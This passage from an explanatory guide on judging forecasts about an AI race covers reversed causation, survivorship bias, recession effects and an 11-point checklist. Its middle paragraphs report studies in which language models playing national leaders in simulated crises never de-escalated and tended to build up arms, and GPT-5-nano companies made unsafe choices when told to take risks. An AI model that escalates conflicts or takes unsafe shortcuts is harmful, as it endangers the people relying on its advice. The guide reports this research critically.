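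Another error is to mistake a result of risk-taking for its cause. Pham and colleagues found an example when they had several copies of GPT-5-nano play companies in a race. When they told the model to take big risks, the companies in the lead made unsafe choices 63% of the time and those in last place 50% of the time. Unsafe work is faster, so the companies that had already taken the most risks were more likely to be in the lead. The difference therefore doesn't show that leading makes a company reckless.

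The same confusion can arise between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing to build superintelligence now, it may feel forced to start if the idea of a race takes hold. An American official who then saw China speed up would take it as proof that the race had been real all along, even though American talk of a race had helped start it. Checking which came first helps in such cases, but it isn't always enough, because racing and bad relations can make each other worse for years.

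The race could also cause a recession if investors lost faith in AI and spending on data centres collapsed. Developers would then have less money, but they and their governments might also expect less from AI, so winning the race would seem less valuable. An assessor who attributed any slowdown in the race to the recession alone would be ignoring this change in expectations. The worked example therefore excludes a recession caused by AI.

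Studying only successful negotiations can make any condition look helpful. Suppose six out of ten agreements between rivals came during a slump. If 60% of the years without an agreement were also slump years, slumps made no difference. A list of treaties with no failed negotiations is a sign of this error, such as one that includes New START and the naval treaty of 1930 but leaves out the Geneva conference.

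Some researchers use language models to stand in for national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. None of them ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under great pressure. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which models tended to build up arms and none calmed a crisis over the course of a simulation. Real leaders do sometimes compromise. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty, and in October 2025 Trump and Xi both backed down in a trade war. An assessor who took the simulation results as forecasts would put the chance of a deal near zero, which is too low.

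Such simulations may be useful for studying the models themselves, especially if governments begin to rely on models for advice. To use the simulations as evidence about leaders, researchers would have to show that people behave the same way in the same game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models bargain over Greenland, did not compare them with people. It lists this among its limitations, where it also notes that "LLMs are not real leaders". *AI Arms and Influence* also argues that simulations need checking against known patterns of human reasoning.

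### A checklist for judging someone else's assessment

1. **Outcome:** Has the assessor named the rivals, the exact step they would take and a deadline? A forecast that "cooperation will improve" can never turn out to be wrong.
2. **Baseline:** What is the chance without the condition, and where does that number come from?
3. **Condition:** How severe is the recession or other change, and what is the assessor comparing it with?
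4. **Evidence:** Does each number come from AI competition, another rivalry, an experiment, a model or somebody's judgement? Invented numbers are acceptable if the assessor labels them.
5. **Model:** Would another reasonable model reverse the direction of the effect?
6. **Overlap:** If the assessor combines several conditions, could they be the same effect under different names?
7. **Order of events:** Did the condition come before the decision, or did the race help to cause it?
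8. **Failures:** Did the assessor look at cases where the condition was present and no agreement followed?
9. **Players:** If the evidence comes from a game, who played it? If language models did, how do people behave in the same game?
10. **Range:** Can the reader see the estimates for each direction and the weight on each, or only an average?
11. **Next evidence:** What could happen in the next year that would change the assessor's mind, and by how much?

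It makes sense to check an assessment's outcome and baseline first, because better evidence can't repair an assessment that fails on either.
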